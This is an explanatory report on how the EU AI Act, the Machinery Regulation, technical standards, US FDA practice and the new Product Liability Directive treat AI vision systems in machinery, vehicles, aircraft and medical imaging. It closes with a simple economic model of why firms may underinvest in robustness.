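The AI Act originally listed machinery in Section A of its Annex I. Manufacturers of products in that section must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI as well as the rules for their own industry. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B, where almost none of those requirements apply directly.

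The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that it writes itself and that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

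Under the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. The meaning of "self-evolving" may therefore determine whether a fixed model has to meet the new AI requirements and who checks it.

### Human oversight and robustness in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

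Awareness alone is a weak remedy. Article 14 does not require a supplier to measure how often reviewers catch the model's errors, although the experiments on mammograms and circuit boards show that this can vary greatly with the design. A supplier could provide a clear display, a training course and a stop button, and still sell a system whose users overlook most of its misses. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which at least gives a hospital a reason to check how well its own readers perform.

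Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Suppliers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this purpose. Suppliers must also protect the system against attacks such as deliberately altered inputs.

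The article requires neither a minimum accuracy nor mathematical proof. A supplier could state only an AUROC, which can hide misses. Useful instructions would give sensitivity and specificity for each main condition of use.

The table shows where the two articles apply after the amendment.

| System | Do Articles 14 and 15 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that only sorts scratched parts | No | None |
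| High-risk AI that stops a robot near a worker | Through new rules under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Medical imaging software that needs third-party assessment | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera software that evaluates workers' performance | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in cars and aircraft | Regulators must take them into account in new rules for those industries | No single date |

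Systems on the market before these dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy an imaging system in July 2028 and use it for years without the supplier having to meet either article. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to avoid major improvements to old systems.

The Commission may still reduce the AI Act's requirements for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, it must identify cases in which an industry's own rules already give equal or better protection, and it can then limit the overlapping parts of the Act.

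### Simplification or weaker protection?

Manufacturers argued that the original law would have made them prove the same thing twice. A company selling a robot with a learned safety function would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Industry associations complained in ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* of a "double or even triple layer of regulation". DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association that campaigned for the change, and "up to" suggests many firms would save less.

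During the negotiations, the German machine builders' association VDMA supported the move to Section B but warned that a halfway solution could create more confusion than it removed. It preferred the original rules to a poor compromise.

The main objection comes from the European Trade Union Confederation, which argues in Social Europe that workers have lost a clear set of protections in exchange for rules nobody has seen. It also says that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate assessments. Its example is a forklift with AI emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him and the driver has to brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

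The Machinery Regulation partly meets this objection. Its recording requirement would cover such a forklift if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But the record is kept only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when an authority asks for it, so the rule gives the driver or a union safety representative no right to see it. Unlike the AI Act, the regulation also has no detailed requirements for training data.

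The AI Act would not have filled the gap in protection that the unions describe until August 2028, because the same amendment postponed the Act's requirements for AI in all regulated products to 2 August 2028, the deadline for the new machinery rules. The original date was August 2027, but the delay also affects medical devices, which stayed in Section A. The move to Section B creates a different risk, that the Commission's rules will be late or weaker than those they replace. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, likewise concludes that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

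The unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like the forklift's brake. This seems unlikely under the present wording, because the brake's purpose is to protect people. A supplier might try to describe a person detector as a convenience feature, but the rule about dangerous failures should prevent that.

### Proof, test evidence or process?

The technical standards mostly set out how engineers should develop and test a learned safety function, and leave them to argue that the result is safe enough.

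| Document | Use | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety functions in general | Guidance, published in 2024 | Suitable methods and a controlled process |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Safety functions in general | Part 3 in draft in April 2026 | Process, methods and system design |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024 | A safety argument supported by tests and data |
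| EASA concept paper | Aircraft | Guidance, issued in 2024 | Documented training, tests and estimates of performance on new data |

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. It sorts AI technology into three groups: engineers can apply existing safety standards to the first, can compensate for the gaps with other methods in the second, and have no known way to show that the third is safe. A deep learning model that recognises people cannot fully satisfy existing standards, because nobody wrote a specification of what a person looks like. Engineers therefore have to compensate, for example with a light curtain that works independently of the model.

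The TS 22440 series builds on that report. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part of the series gives guidance on risk factors, methods and architectures. The series also considers how security threats can affect safety, according to another BSI proposal. Neither series is a harmonised standard, so following it does not by itself create a legal presumption that a machine complies.

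ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI. A developer sets safety requirements for the model, shows that the training and test data suit them, and combines the results into a safety case like Waymo's. The developer also has to keep checking the model after release. The acceptable miss rate for a pedestrian detector depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and where it drives, so the document does not set a single rate for all detectors.

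Aviation guidance comes closest to requiring a mathematical guarantee. Engineers trace each requirement in ordinary aircraft software to the code that fulfils it, but a trained network has no line of code for "recognise a runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposes learning assurance, a documented process for choosing data, training a model and testing it. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will work, shows that the data cover them, and estimates how far performance could fall on new images. The model must also remain stable under small changes to its input.

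Formal verification can supply some of this evidence. EASA studied it with the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace in the 2023 ForMuLA project, and a supplement to DO-178C already allows proofs to replace some tests of conventional software. But EASA's guidance does not require a proof that a vision model will always recognise a runway. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications based on this work. The July 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, a weaker instruction than the one for machinery.

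Until harmonised standards for AI exist, manufacturers have to assess risks using current technical standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that they also consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability. A manufacturer that ignored published evidence about lighting changes would therefore take a legal risk, even if no standard required it to test for them.

### Medical imaging in the United States

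US regulation gives more weight to testing the person and the software together. Most image-analysis products reach the market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Federal rules require evidence that software for finding and characterising suspected cancers improves readers' performance. Developers usually ask a group of radiologists to read the same images with and without the software.

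This test addresses a question that Article 14 leaves open, but its results can still be too favourable. The image sets usually contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, which makes misses less likely. Showing that a product is equivalent to an older one also does not establish that either is good enough. A screening trial such as MASAI gives stronger evidence but takes years.

The FDA also lets a developer agree with it on future updates in advance. The developer describes the planned changes, the tests each new version must pass and the likely effects on patients. It can then release versions that fit the plan without a new application. This makes it easier to correct a model when scanners or patients change, provided the agreed tests include the conditions in which the model might get worse.

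### Who pays when someone is hurt

Suppose an inspection camera misses a cracked brake disc, the brake fails and a pedestrian is injured. The pedestrian can claim against the manufacturers of the disc and the car because the product was defective, whether a model or a person missed the crack. The disc maker may then try to recover the money from the camera's supplier, usually under their contract.

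If a robot hits a worker because its camera failed to detect them, the defective product is the robot or its safety system. The worker can claim against that product's manufacturer and also receive any workers' compensation that national law provides. If a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked, the patient may have a negligence claim against the hospital and another claim against the software's maker. The claim against the maker requires the software to be defective, and a single miss does not prove a defect, since no detector finds every tumour.

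The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It also removes a €500 threshold for property damage and no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability.

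The most important changes for image-reading AI concern evidence and updates. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be true but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The colleague injured in a forklift accident could therefore get access to records kept for the authorities under the Machinery Regulation.

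A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale if the product is still under its control and the defect comes from a software update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for a model that fails in dim light, because researchers have documented such failures for years.

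Manufacturers cannot reduce what they owe a victim by pointing out that an operator should have caught the error, so they have a reason to test whether human oversight works before they rely on it.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used solely for work. A factory that loses a week's production because of a faulty inspection system therefore has to rely on its contract. Claims that a hospital or factory used AI carelessly still depend on each country's law, because in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for common rules on such claims.

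### Why a firm may spend too little on robustness

Liability gives a firm an incentive to prevent harm only to the extent that the firm expects to pay for it. If it spends x on robustness, its expected cost is

firm's cost = x + s × p(x) × H

where p(x) is the probability of an accident after that spending, H is the total harm and s is the share of the harm that the firm pays for. A firm that pays for everything keeps spending until the last euro prevents one euro of expected harm. If it pays for only 20%, it stops when another euro would still have prevented €5 of harm.

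The same incentive raises the threshold. On the invented line, a miss costs €500 and a false alarm €5, so the best threshold is a defect probability of about 1%. If the factory pays only €100 of the €500 and others bear the rest, its cheapest threshold rises to 5/105, or about 4.8%. The table uses the four groups of parts from the earlier referral example, with no human review.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost to the factory | Total cost |
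|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 198 | €1,490 | €3,490 |
| 4.8% | 10 | 10 | €1,050 | €5,050 |

The higher threshold saves the factory €440 per 10,000 parts but doubles the misses and costs others an extra €2,000. Because the factory pays for all the false alarms, it has a much stronger incentive to reduce them than to reduce misses.

The factory also undervalues robustness to bad light. If the light is bad 5% of the time, preventing the extra errors is worth about €143,000 a year in total but only about €68,000 to this factory. It would turn down a solution that cost €100,000 a year, even though the total savings would be greater.

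A firm may escape part of the cost because some victims never learn that a product caused their injury, and others cannot afford to sue. A firm can also go bankrupt before it has paid everyone. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the bankruptcy problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an uninsured firm with assets of €5 million causes €50 million of harm, it can pay at most a tenth of the harm. A small supplier of vision software could easily be in this position when its model goes into thousands of robots.

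Contracts can move the cost of an error away from the firm that could prevent it most cheaply. The new directive lets a manufacturer that builds software into its product agree not to recover compensation from a small software company. The victim can still claim against either firm, but if the manufacturer pays, the software company loses much of its incentive to improve the model. The manufacturer could demand test results for each update as a condition of accepting such a clause.

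Safety rules that apply before sale can correct some of this underinvestment, because a firm has to follow them whether or not it could pay for an accident. Compulsory insurance can also help, but only if the premium depends on the risk. If a factory pays the same premium with a well-tested detector as with a poor one, testing does not lower its insurance costs. An insurer could offer a discount for regular checks with reference parts, or for evidence that the detector works in poor light.
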